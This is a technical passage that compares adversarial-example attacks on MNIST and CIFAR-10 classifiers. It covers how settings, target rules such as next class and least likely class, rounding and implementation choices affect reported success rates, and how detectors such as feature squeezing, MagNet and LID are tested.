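FGSM's success rate of 46% is also surprisingly low compared with the rates in other papers. At the same ε, FGSM fooled Mądry and colleagues' network on about 94% of the images, and Feinman and colleagues got nearly the same result.

Chance can't explain a gap this large, since with 100 images the 95% confidence interval around 46% runs from roughly 36% to 56%. ε can't explain it either, and FGSM has almost no other settings, which leaves the network, its training and the way the code computes the loss. For instance, if a network is so confident that its loss gradient rounds to zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but it would be worth checking before crediting a low FGSM success rate to a defence.

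### Which settings to check

Most of the differences above come from settings that a results table may leave out. The next table lists the important settings and whether each usually raises or lowers the result.

| Setting | Change | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 | The same ε allows half the change, so FGSM and BIM succeed less often. The same altered image has twice the L2 and L∞ distance. |
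| ε | Higher limit | FGSM and BIM succeed more often, with more distortion. |
| Choice of ε | Smallest that works on each image, instead of one fixed value | Average distortion falls, and success rises if the search can go above the fixed value. |
| Step count | More BIM steps at the same ε | Success rises. |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first success instead of running on | Distortion and confidence both fall. |
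| κ | Higher | Distortion and confidence rise, and images transfer better to other networks. |
| Search steps | Fewer steps or fewer values of c in a Carlini-Wagner attack | Distortion rises, and some attacks may fail. |
| Pixel budget | Lower limit for JSMA | Success falls. So does the average pixel count, if it covers only successes. |
| Rounding | Save pixels as 256 grey levels | Some barely successful attacks fail unless the attacker repairs them. |
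| Definition of success | Any wrong digit instead of one chosen digit | Success rises. |
| Distance limit | Count only successes within a limit | Success and average distortion both fall. |

The pixel scale is the easiest of these to get wrong. An ε of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1 is only 0.15 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A scale from −0.5 to 0.5 has the same width as the usual one, so ε needs no conversion.

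κ should affect distortion more than success when the network has no defence. In their earlier note, Xu and colleagues kept the attacks' default settings, except that they cut CW2's maximum from 10,000 steps to 1,000. With next-class targets on 1,000 MNIST images, CW2 succeeded 99.9% of the time and the other two Carlini-Wagner attacks always did. The confident versions in the later paper succeeded 99% and 100% of the time. A reader who sees only these success rates would never guess how much the distortion depends on κ.

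The definition of success can also change the reported success rate for the same images. Xu and colleagues report that JSMA reached the next digit on 71 of 100 images, while the network still classified 27 correctly. It must have classified the other two as some other wrong digit. JSMA's success rate is 71% as a targeted attack and 73% if any mistake counts. The difference is small here, but it can be much larger when a defence moves images away from the target class without restoring the correct one.

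Papers also choose their seed images differently. If the network already misclassifies a seed image, an untargeted attack succeeds without changing it. Including such images has little effect on MNIST results, because a network with 99.5% accuracy misclassifies only about 5 images in 1,000. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's network misclassified about 20% of unmodified images, so including them could change an untargeted result considerably.

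### Rounding to 256 grey levels

Carlini and Wagner note that most earlier work ignored the rounding needed to save an altered image. JSMA avoids this rounding by making pixels fully black or fully white, which a file can store exactly.

Even if rounding moved all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by the maximum of half a grey level, or 0.00196, the L2 distance between the image before and after rounding would be only

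0.00196 × 28 ≈ 0.055,

which is 3% of CW2's average distortion of 1.76. Average distances on MNIST therefore hardly depend on whether a paper rounds.

Success rates are more sensitive to rounding, which can undo a CW2 attack with κ at 0 unless the attacker repairs the image. A higher κ leaves a margin against this, so the high-confidence images of Xu and colleagues should easily remain adversarial after rounding.

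Rounding is a bigger problem for small colour photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so rounding can move it by up to 0.11, a third of CW2's average distortion of 0.33 on that dataset. A success rate measured without rounding can therefore include many images that no longer fool the classifier after they are saved.

Rounding can also push an image past a strict distance limit. An FGSM image made with an ε of 0.3 can differ from its seed image by 0.302 after rounding, and a program that rejects everything above 0.3 would count it as a failure. Rounding towards the seed image avoids this.

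### Different code for the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack can give different results even with the same stated settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not MNIST, and ran only untargeted attacks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined.

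To rank the attacks, they first recorded the smallest distance that any attack had found for each image. They then plotted how the network's accuracy falls as the permitted distance grows, once for the attack under test and once for this combined best result. The score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the distance at which the combined best result brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. An attack that always finds the smallest known distance scores 100%.

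Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known distances for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack finds distances of 1, 3 and 3 for the first three and fails on the fourth. Here ε₀ is 4, A* is 2.5 and A is 2.75, so the score is 1.25/1.5, or about 83%. This score penalises the failure, unlike an average over successes.

On CIFAR-10 with L∞ distance, the Foolbox library's BIM came third with 94.6%. A version of APGD, a later form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, came first with 97.6%. FGSM scored 62.9% and CW∞ 62.5%, both in the bottom five. BIM and CW∞ were in the opposite order in Carlini and Wagner's MNIST results.

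The limit on passes may explain much of the reversal. CW∞ solves a long series of problems as it lowers its cap and searches for c, so 2,000 passes may end the attack long before it would finish. Cinà and colleagues also searched for the smallest successful ε for BIM and averaged the scores over five networks, four of which had defences. CW∞'s low score shows that it is a poor choice when passes are tightly limited, but not that it finds worse images when allowed to finish.

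Some of the largest gaps were between versions of the same attack. For L1 distance, which adds up the absolute pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. By default, the toolbox restarted the attack five times instead of running it once, and it used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller distances. On ImageNet with L2 distance, the original version scored 36.2% and the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observed that these two versions used different loss functions by default.

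They also found that one implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough. It therefore completes fewer steps under a fixed limit. Other programs crashed on certain inputs.

A name such as "BIM" or "CW" therefore refers to a family of programs more than a single procedure. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. They also complain that existing attacks define optimality in ways that can't be compared.

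AttackBench can't settle the pixel-count question, because the six L0 implementations it scores include neither JSMA nor CW0. Its method would work on MNIST, though. Running JSMA and CW0 on the same network and images, with the same budget and a low κ, would answer the question without the indirect arithmetic above.

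## What changes when the target is the next class or the least likely class?

The comparison above used next-class targets. Xu and colleagues also aimed the same attacks at the least likely class, and JSMA's success rate fell from 71% to 48% on the same 100 digits. The Carlini-Wagner attacks still succeeded but needed larger changes.

### The two rules

Let L be the true digit of the seed image x, and F(x)ᵢ the probability that the network gives to digit i. The target t is then

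- **Next:** t = (L + 1) mod 10
- **LL:** t = argminᵢ F(x)ᵢ

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, so 9 + 1 becomes 0. "Argmin" means the digit with the lowest probability. The attacker applies either rule once, to the seed image, and keeps that target even if another digit becomes less likely during the attack.

The printed formulas can be misleading. Xu and colleagues write LL as the minimum of the prediction vector, which, taken literally, is a probability rather than a digit. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) gives the Next formula for both targets. This must be a mistake, because the paper's results for the two targets differ.

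Suppose a network produces these invented logits for an image of a 7:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −3 | −1 | −8 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

Next gives 8, because 7 + 1 = 8. LL gives 6, which has the lowest logit and so the lowest probability, about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The probability of an 8 is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, some 3,000 times higher. At the start of a Carlini-Wagner attack, the true digit's logit would exceed the target's by 12 under Next and by 20 under LL. The most likely wrong digit is 9, whose logit is only 7 below the true digit's, but neither rule picks it.

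LL is safer to compute from the logits than from the probabilities. On a distilled network, several probabilities can round to zero, and a program may then return the first of the tied digits.

Next needs the true label, while LL needs only the network's output.

### Where the rules came from

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely-class method for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers often cause uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

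"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", which introduced the least-likely-class (LL) attack, also describes untargeted attacks as sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and distinct. The reason for inventing LL therefore doesn't apply to digits, because confusing a 3 with a 5 is already a clear error. On MNIST, LL is mainly useful as a harder targeted test.

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kurakin and colleagues measured how often the network still gave the correct answer, so an image that missed its target still lowered the score if the network assigned it to another wrong class. On that measure, the LL version of BIM made the network misclassify most ImageNet photographs even at a fairly small ε. Untargeted BIM stopped improving once ε reached about 48 on the 0-to-255 scale.

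In the opening illustration of Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, all three of their attacks use the next-class rule, making the classifier assign each image to the class numbered one higher. Carlini and Wagner give no reason for this, and the convention may be older, since adding one is about the simplest way to get a wrong label. They used other rules for their measurements, described below.

### What each rule samples

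There are 90 ways to pair a starting digit with a different target digit. Next-class targeting uses ten of them, from 0→1 and 1→2 up to 9→0. Numerical order is unrelated to the digits' shapes, so these ten pairs are an arbitrary selection.

Next-class targets are at least balanced, because each digit serves once as the starting digit and once as the target. If an attack's difficulty were the sum of one amount for the starting digit and another for the target digit, then with equal numbers of images per digit, the average difficulty for next-class targets would equal the average over all 90 pairs. Any difference has to come from particular pairs that are easier or harder than their two digits would suggest.

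LL targets have no such balance. They can differ between two images of the same digit, but one digit may also be the target for many images if the network usually ranks it last. Xu and colleagues don't report which digits were the LL targets.

The target under LL also depends on the network. Two research groups that start from the same images attack the same image-target pairs under Next, but not necessarily under LL. The same problem arises when a defence retrains the classifier, because the least likely class may change with the weights. A detector that doesn't change the classifier avoids this.

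### Which digits are hard to reach?

Papernot and colleagues broke down their JSMA results by digit pair, using 90,000 attacks on the test set. The success rate was lower for attacks that started from 0, 2 or 8 and higher for those that started from 1, 7 or 9. Targets 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Pairs with low success rates also tended to need more changed pixels when the attack succeeded.

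Next-class targets therefore vary widely in difficulty. The pair 0→1 is hard because 0 is a hard class to start from and 1 is a hard class to reach, whereas 7→8 and 9→0 have easy starting classes and easy targets.

Because average distortion leaves out the failures, Papernot and colleagues defined a hardness measure that combines distortion with success. They ran JSMA with nine different pixel budgets, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the image, or 2 to 300 pixels. For each budget k, let τₖ be the success rate and dₖ the average share of pixels changed. The hardness of turning digit s into digit t is approximately

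H(s, t) = Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (dₖ + dₖ₊₁) / 2,

which is the area under the curve of distortion against success rate. If three budgets gave success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 2%, 4% and 6%, the hardness would be

0.4 × 3% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%.

The measure can rate a pair as less hard when the attack fails on it more often. If another pair had the same distortions but success rates of only 10%, 30% and 50%, its hardness would be 1.6%, half as much. The comparison is fair only if the largest budget brings every pair close to the same success rate. That was probably true for most pairs, since JSMA succeeded about 97% of the time with a much smaller budget, but the measure may understate how hard the hardest pairs are.

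Papernot and colleagues also looked for a way to predict hardness without running the attack. Their "adversarial distance" is 1 minus the share of pixels with a non-zero score in the first saliency map. If 40 of the 784 pixels had a non-zero score, the distance would be 1 − 40/784, or about 0.95. A high distance means JSMA has few useful pixels to start with. In their experiments, they counted pairs of pixels instead, and the average distance for each pair of digits followed a pattern similar to that of the hardness scores. LL selects its target from the ranking of the outputs alone, without this kind of information.

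Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) give a second breakdown by digit, for a different attack, in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. They ran untargeted FGSM on the MNIST test images with ε = 0.2 and recorded the digit the network predicted for each altered image. The next table compares the two studies. For FGSM, a digit counts as an easy target if the network misclassified many images of other digits as that digit.

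| | JSMA | Untargeted FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy starting digits | 1, 7, 9 | 1, 6, 9 |
| Hard starting digits | 0, 2, 8 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Easy targets | 0, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 8 |
| Hard targets | 1, 7 | 0, 1, 6 |

Across the studies, 8 is an easy target and 1 is a hard one, but the results for 0 conflict completely. The studies used different networks and attacks, so a ranking of digits from one attack may not hold for another.

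Individual next-class pairs vary even more. FGSM turned 38.5% of the 7s into 8s but only 0.4% of the 6s into 7s. Averaged over the ten starting digits, 7.1% of the images were misread as the next digit, compared with the 10.0% expected if the misread images were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Without the 7s, the next-digit average drops to 3.6%. This suggests that most next-class targets are less natural mistakes than a randomly chosen wrong digit.

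This is only indirect evidence about targeted attacks, because untargeted FGSM isn't directed at a particular digit. Wei and colleagues also tried targeted FGSM on a single image of a 1, with ε from 0.1 to 0.4. The attack succeeded at 0.1 when the target was 8 and at 0.15 when it was 7, but it needed 0.3 when the target was 2 (the next class) or 3. It failed for the other five digits at any ε they tried.

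Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attack and found that, for hard pairs of starting and target digits, more pixels had to change before the image left its starting class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for every pair. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some digits. That could explain why some starting digits are hard, but not why the same image is harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8.

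Another possible reason is that JSMA's main version only brightens pixels, so it can't erase the strokes that distinguish a 0 or an 8 from a 1. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because few images landed on 1 under FGSM either, and FGSM can darken pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks can also brighten or darken pixels. In their pictures, which use one image of each starting digit, the most noticeable changes came from turning a 7 into a 6. That fits better with the FGSM results, where only 0.1% of the 7s became 6s, than with the JSMA results, where 7 was an easy digit to start from and 6 was not among the hardest targets.

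### How much harder is LL than Next?

Xu and colleagues applied both target rules to the same 100 seed images. The table gives each attack's success rate and its average distortion, measured by the distance that the attack is designed to keep small.

| Attack | Success, Next | Success, LL | Distortion, Next | Distortion, LL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 71% | 48% | 4.7% of pixels | 5.3% of pixels | 13% |
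| CW0 | 100% | 100% | 4.7% of pixels | 6.0% of pixels | 28% |
| CW2 | 99% | 100% | L2 of 2.87 | L2 of 3.22 | 12% |
| CW∞ | 100% | 100% | L∞ of 0.251 | L∞ of 0.278 | 11% |

A harder target increases the distortion of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which have no distance limit. JSMA probably has a pixel budget, so a harder target mostly makes it fail more often. The 13% for JSMA is likely too low, since the average seems to leave out the 52 images on which the attack failed.

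Part of JSMA's drop in success comes from counting only the images that the network classified as the target. Of the 100 LL images, the network classified 48 as the target and 40 correctly, so it must have classified the other 12 as some other wrong digit. If any mistake counted, JSMA would score 60% with LL and 73% with Next, and the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 13.

The drop is also specific to MNIST. On CIFAR-10, JSMA succeeded 100% of the time with Next and 98% with LL, although LL raised the share of changed pixels from 7.9% to 9.8%. CW2's distortion rose by 24% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet, compared with 12% on MNIST. The least likely of 1,000 classes is probably a more extreme target than the least likely of ten, which may explain the larger increase on ImageNet. But CIFAR-10 and MNIST both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain why the increase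 on CIFAR-10 was twice as large.

A high κ may also hide some of the difference between Next and LL on MNIST. Sharma and Chen state that Xu and colleagues used κ = 10, which is consistent with the high confidence of those images. In the worked example, the attack must close a gap of 12 for Next and 20 for LL, so LL requires 67% more movement in the logits. Setting κ = 10 adds 10 to each, for totals of 22 and 30, so LL requires only 36% more.

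Sharma and Chen ran their own CW2 attacks on the same MNIST network, using a different random sample of 100 images. At κ = 10, the average L2 distance was 1.96 without a target, 2.75 with Next and 3.21 with LL. The distance therefore increased more from untargeted to Next (40%) than from Next to LL (17%).

### Best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner used neither rule for their main results. They defined three cases instead:

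- **Best case:** attack all nine wrong digits and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- **Average case:** pick one wrong digit at random, with equal chances.
- **Worst case:** attack all nine wrong digits and report the one that was hardest to reach.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. Each requires nine attacks per image, while Next, LL and the average case require one. The table gives the average distortion on MNIST with κ = 0.

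| Attack and distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW0, pixels | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CW2, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CW∞, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 (42% success) | No successes |

The hardest target digit requires nearly twice the L2 or L∞ distortion of the easiest, and nearly four times as many changed pixels. FGSM could make the classifier mistake every image for at least one wrong digit, but for every image there was also at least one target digit it could not reach at any ε.

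The worst case in each row is that row's hardest digit, which may differ between CW0 and CW∞.

### Is the least likely class the hardest target?

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, every targeted attack on all three datasets needed more distortion to reach the least likely class (LL) than the next class (Next). LL is therefore the harder target on average, but it seems to be much easier than the worst case, even though it is often treated as a low-compute substitute for it.

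The two sets of MNIST results allow a rough estimate of how close LL comes to the worst case. Distortion rose by 106% for CW0, 48% for CW2 and 44% for CW∞ from the average case to the worst case, and by 28%, 12% and 11% from Next to LL. If Next is about as hard as a random target, LL covers only about a quarter of the gap between average and worst for all three attacks. The two experiments used similar networks but different values of κ. A higher κ shrinks relative differences, so the true share may be larger.

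There is a simple reason why the lowest probability doesn't have to mean the greatest distance. If the logits changed linearly with the pixels, the smallest L2 change that brings the target level with the true digit would be

(Z(x)_L − Z(x)ₜ) / ‖∇(Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)_L)‖₂.

The numerator is the gap in the logits, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes when the image moves in the most effective direction. LL depends only on the gap. In the worked example, suppose the gap of 20 for the 6 closes at a rate of 10 per unit of L2 distance, and the gap of 12 for the 8 closes at a rate of 5. Reaching the 6 then takes a distance of 2.0 and reaching the 8 takes 2.4, so the next class is harder to reach than the least likely one.

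The "Least Likely" column in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results probably covers the hardest random target for each image, not the class with the lowest probability, because their text says that they approximated the worst case on ImageNet by attacking 100 random targets per image. CW2's average rose from 0.96 for random targets to 2.22 in that column, and CW0's count rose from 410 pixels to 5,200. The 131% increase for CW2 also supports this interpretation, since Xu and colleagues measured an increase of only 54% between Next and LL, though on a different network.

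A direct test would be easy on MNIST. Anyone who runs all nine targets on each image, as Carlini and Wagner did, could count how often the least likely digit requires the largest perturbation.

### Is a harder target harder to detect?

The least-likely-class (LL) attack is harder to carry out than the next-class attack because the attacker has to change the image more. That larger change can make LL images easier to detect.

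Least-likely-class (LL) images can also be harder to clean. When Xu and colleagues turned every pixel of the altered digits fully black or white, the network correctly classified 83% of CW2's next-class images but only 66% of its LL images. Yet their detector flagged LL images at least as often as next-class images for each targeted attack on MNIST. This is possible because the detector flags an image when cleaning changes the network's output a lot, even if the new answer is still wrong.

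The pattern depends on the dataset and on κ. When Sharma and Chen raised κ to evade the same detector, CW2's least-likely-class images mostly evaded it more often than its next-class images on MNIST, but less often on CIFAR-10. Distortion alone doesn't determine how easily an attack is detected. In earlier results from Feinman and colleagues, BIM-b changed MNIST digits about twice as much as BIM-a but was harder to detect.

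The detection rates for Next and LL are also harder to compare because they cover only successful adversarial examples, and JSMA succeeded on 71 images with Next but 48 with LL. The rates are therefore measured on different sets of images, and the LL set probably leaves out more of the difficult ones. Comparing the rates only on seed images where both targets succeeded would remove this problem.

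## How is a detector tested with these attacks?

The detection results for next-class and least-likely-class images came from a test of feature squeezing, a detector that Xu and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2018. The test settings affect the score nearly as much as the detector does.

### Comparing an image with a simpler copy

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the image as it arrives and again on one or more simplified copies. A clean digit should get almost the same probabilities each time. An altered digit often doesn't, because the simplification removes part of what the attacker added. If s(x) is the simplified copy of x, the score is

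score(x) = Σᵢ |F(x)ᵢ − F(s(x))ᵢ|,

which runs from 0 (identical probabilities) to 2 (complete certainty about two different digits). With three classes, probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 on the image and 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01 on the copy give a score of 0.94 + 0.93 + 0.01 = 1.88. The detector flags every image whose score is above a threshold. With several kinds of copy, it uses the largest score.

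Xu and colleagues used two kinds of simplification on MNIST:

- **Fewer grey levels.** With b bits per pixel, the squeezer multiplies each value by 2ᵇ − 1, rounds it to a whole number and divides by 2ᵇ − 1 again. With one bit, every pixel below 0.5 becomes black and the rest become white.
- **Median smoothing.** The squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels.

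Neither the one-bit pixel reduction nor the 2 × 2 filter needs training or changes the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on clean digits is 99.43% without squeezing, 99.33% with one-bit pixels and 99.28% with the 2 × 2 filter.

### The protocol

The MNIST test goes as follows:

1. Take the first 100 test images that the classifier reads correctly.
2. Run all ten attack settings on each of them, using the classifier's gradients and ignoring the detector. This gives 1,000 attacked images.
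3. Round every pixel to one of 256 grey levels.
4. Add 1,000 clean test images.
5. Split the 2,000 images into two halves at random.
6. On the clean images in one half, find a threshold that at most 5% of them exceed.
7. On the other half, measure how many successful attacks, failed attacks and clean images the detector flags.

The number of seed images is small because the slowest attacks take too long to run on the whole test set. At the speeds Xu and colleagues report, running CW0 and CW∞ with both targets on all 10,000 test images would have taken about 28 days.

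Rounding the adversarial images to whole grey levels matters more when testing a detector than when testing the attacks alone. Without it, a squeezer that reduces the number of grey levels could score well by removing fractions of a grey level that an 8-bit image file can't store.

In their slides, Xu and colleagues call the attacker in step 2 "oblivious", which is another name for zero-knowledge. An adaptive attacker gets past the same detector far more often.

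### Why "eleven attacks" means ten on MNIST

Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that feature squeezing detects examples from eleven attacks, at a rate of 98% on MNIST. They left out DeepFool on MNIST, so the 98% covers only the other ten.

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. It starts by approximating the logits as linear in the pixels. Under this approximation, the images classified as a 3 form a region with flat faces, at most one for each other digit, and DeepFool moves the image to the nearest face. Because the real logits aren't linear, it then makes a new approximation at the new position and repeats until the label changes.

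On this network, the attack produced unrecognisable MNIST images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the linear approximation fits this model poorly, which could make the attack's steps badly wrong. An image is not a useful adversarial example if a person can't read the digit, so omitting the attack is reasonable. This leaves the two L∞ attacks as the only untargeted ones on MNIST.

### Results by attack and target

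The next table gives detection rates on successful adversarial examples. The last column combines one-bit pixels with the 2 × 2 filter, the best combination Xu and colleagues found. They report only rates, but the rates determine the counts. For example, the FGSM rates of 61.5%, 73.1% and 38.5% fit 16, 19 and 10 out of 26 images.

| Attack | Target | Images | One-bit | 2 × 2 median | 3 × 3 median | One-bit and 2 × 2 |
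|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 26 | 100% | 73.1% | 38.5% | 100% |
| BIM | None | 47 | 97.9% | 27.7% | 10.6% | 97.9% |
| CW∞ | Next | 52 | 100% | 100% | 80.8% | 100% |
| CW∞ | LL | 53 | 100% | 100% | 83.0% | 100% |
| CW2 | Next | 54 | 100% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 100% |
| CW2 | LL | 48 | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
| CW0 | Next | 45 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| CW0 | LL | 48 | 56.3% | 93.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
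| JSMA | Next | 32 | 100% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 100% |
| JSMA | LL | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | | 433 | 90.3% | 86.8% | 78.1% | 98.2% |

The combined detector missed eight images, one from BIM and seven from CW0. Its detection rates for the two CW0 targets, 91.1% and 93.8%, reflect four misses and three, a difference too small to show which target is harder to detect. Perfect scores on small groups also call for some caution, because a detector that catches 89% of FGSM images in the long run would still catch 26 out of 26 about one time in twenty.

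### Why each squeezer misses what it misses

An L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7. One-bit rounding returns these pixels to 0 and 1. Only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8 can end up on the wrong side of 0.5, and a typical digit has few of those. After rounding, the classifier labeled 87% of the BIM images and all of the CW∞ images correctly.

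Squeezing to two bits per pixel instead of one lowers the detection of BIM from 97.9% to 6.4%. The available levels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so a black pixel that the attack raises to 0.3 rounds to 0.33. The squeezer therefore keeps the attacker's change and makes it slightly larger.

CW0 changes about 37 pixels for a next-class target and can push them almost all the way from black to white. A pixel at 0.99 rounds to 1, so rounding doesn't remove the change, and the classifier classified none of the CW0 images correctly after rounding. The detector still flagged 56% of them. Rounding also turns the digit's grey edges black or white, which probably moved the probabilities enough to cross the very low threshold of 0.0005.

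JSMA also turns pixels white, yet the detector scores 100% on it with one-bit pixels. The likely reason is that the network is only about 75% sure of its answer on JSMA's images, compared with 99.99% on CW0's. For a score of 0.0005, the top probability has to move by about 0.00025. With two classes, that takes a shift of 0.0013 in the gap between the logits when the top probability is 0.75, but a shift of about 1.25, nearly a thousand times as much, when it is 0.9999. The perfect score on JSMA is therefore weak evidence that one-bit rounding can deal with L0 attacks, and a version of JSMA that kept going after its first success might do much better against it.

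The median filter can remove changes that rounding leaves in place. If a 2 × 2 window contains one white pixel and three black ones, the two middle values are both 0, so the white pixel disappears. If it contains two white pixels, the middle values are 0 and 1, and the code takes the larger, so the white stays. In a 3 × 3 window, white stays only if at least five of the nine pixels are white. This removes larger clumps of specks but also erases any stroke only one pixel wide. The damage to clean digits raises the detection threshold from 0.0029 to 0.0390, which lets more attacks through.

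Median smoothing does little when an attack changes neighboring pixels by the same amount. If all four pixels in a window go from 0 to 0.3, their median is 0.3. The 2 × 2 filter therefore catches only 28% of BIM images, so the detector needs both squeezers.

### What the headline figure leaves out

The 98% detection rate covers only successful attacks. The detector flagged just 20% of the failed ones, or 13 out of 65 if the counts are right. Xu and colleagues sensibly separate the two groups because an alarm on a failed attack gives useful warning of an attempt, but missing a failed attack does no direct harm. Pooling the groups would have given a rate of about 88%, so a reader comparing two detectors has to know whether each paper's rate includes failed attacks.

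The false positive rate on the second half was 3.98%, or 20 of 502 clean images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. Half of the test set is attacks, but if only one image in 1,000 were adversarial, then out of 100,000 images the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks and also flag nearly 4,000 clean digits. Only about one alarm in 40 would be for a real attack. Xu and colleagues limit false positives rather than simply maximising accuracy because most real inputs are benign.

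The threshold depends only on clean images, which is a strength of the protocol. However, Xu and colleagues chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and reporting the one that detected the ten attacks best, so the 98% is probably a little higher than it would be on attacks not used in the choice. The effect should be small because there were so few combinations to choose from on MNIST.

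An earlier test by the same group shows how much the protocol can affect a result. In their note on the Carlini-Wagner attacks, Xu and colleagues used the 2 × 2 filter alone, 1,000 seed images, and the three attacks with next-class targets and without a target. The filter caught 99.3% of the attacks with 1.7% false positives. In the later test it caught between 82% and 100% of Carlini-Wagner images, depending on the setting, even though the threshold was 40 times lower, which should have caught more. The earlier attacks were most likely easier to catch because they ran close to their default settings, without the push for high confidence. Xu and colleagues also set the earlier threshold by maximising accuracy on a training half that included attacked images.

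### MagNet at the same false positive rate

MagNet, by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, is similar to feature squeezing. Both compare predictions on an image and a filtered copy, but MagNet's filter is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits tends to rebuild the digit without the attacker's additions.

Xu and colleagues configured MagNet as its paper describes and ran it on their own attacked images. MagNet flagged only 0.40% of clean MNIST images, so they raised the threshold of their own detector, feature squeezing, until it also flagged 0.40%.

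| Detector | Successful attacks | All attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 78.75% | 69.08% | 0.40% |
| MagNet | 95.61% | 91.77% | 0.40% |

MagNet is clearly better than feature squeezing on digits, though the order reverses on the colour images of CIFAR-10. On digits, MagNet missed about 19 successful attacks and feature squeezing missed about 92. Judging by the two columns, MagNet also flagged around 43 of the 65 failed attacks, while feature squeezing flagged 3. MagNet seems to react to the alteration itself, whether or not it fooled the classifier.

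Feature squeezing's detection rate fell from 98% to 79% on the same images when only the threshold was made stricter, so a detection rate means little without a false positive rate. However, the stricter threshold depends on a couple of unusual digits, because a false positive rate of 0.40% here is two clean images out of about 500. Xu and colleagues also compared the detectors only at this strict setting, not at the 5% limit they had used to set their own threshold.

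They defend their own method by noting that MagNet takes longer to set up and that an attacker can compute gradients through all of it.

### Detectors that train on the attacks

The detector of Feinman and colleagues, which combines density and uncertainty, predates feature squeezing and follows a different protocol. For an image x with predicted class t, its density is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

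where φ is the output of the last hidden layer, σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance, and the sum covers the training images of class t. For the uncertainty, the detector runs the network 50 times, each time with a random half of certain units switched off. A logistic regression combines the two numbers. Feinman and colleagues trained it on examples of every attack in their set, so it had seen the attacks before the test began.

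In their test, the detector must also not flag noisy images, a requirement that feature squeezing never had to meet. For every attacked image, they made a noisy one with a change of about the same size. For JSMA and CW0, they flipped as many randomly chosen pixels as the attack had changed. This is a good control on MNIST, where a detector could otherwise score well by spotting haze or specks.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the method of Ma and colleagues, keeps the noisy images and changes the measurement. It measures how fast the number of neighbouring images grows with distance from the image under test. For each layer of the network, it takes the distances r₁ to rₖ from the image to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean images, with rₖ the largest, and computes

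LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹.

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4, while three at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. LID is high when the neighbours are almost equally far away, as they tend to be in a space with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is near its outside. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID because they lie slightly off the surface that ordinary digits occupy, with neighbours from several parts of it. They used k = 20 on MNIST. A logistic regression again classifies each input, using one LID value per layer.

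They also rebuilt the density and uncertainty detector and tested it alongside their own. The table shows the AUC for each attack on MNIST.

| Attack | Density and uncertainty, original | Density and uncertainty, rebuilt | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.6% | 82.4% | 96.9% |
| BIM-a | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| BIM-b | 82.1% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| JSMA | 98.1% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.9% | 95.4% | 99.2% |

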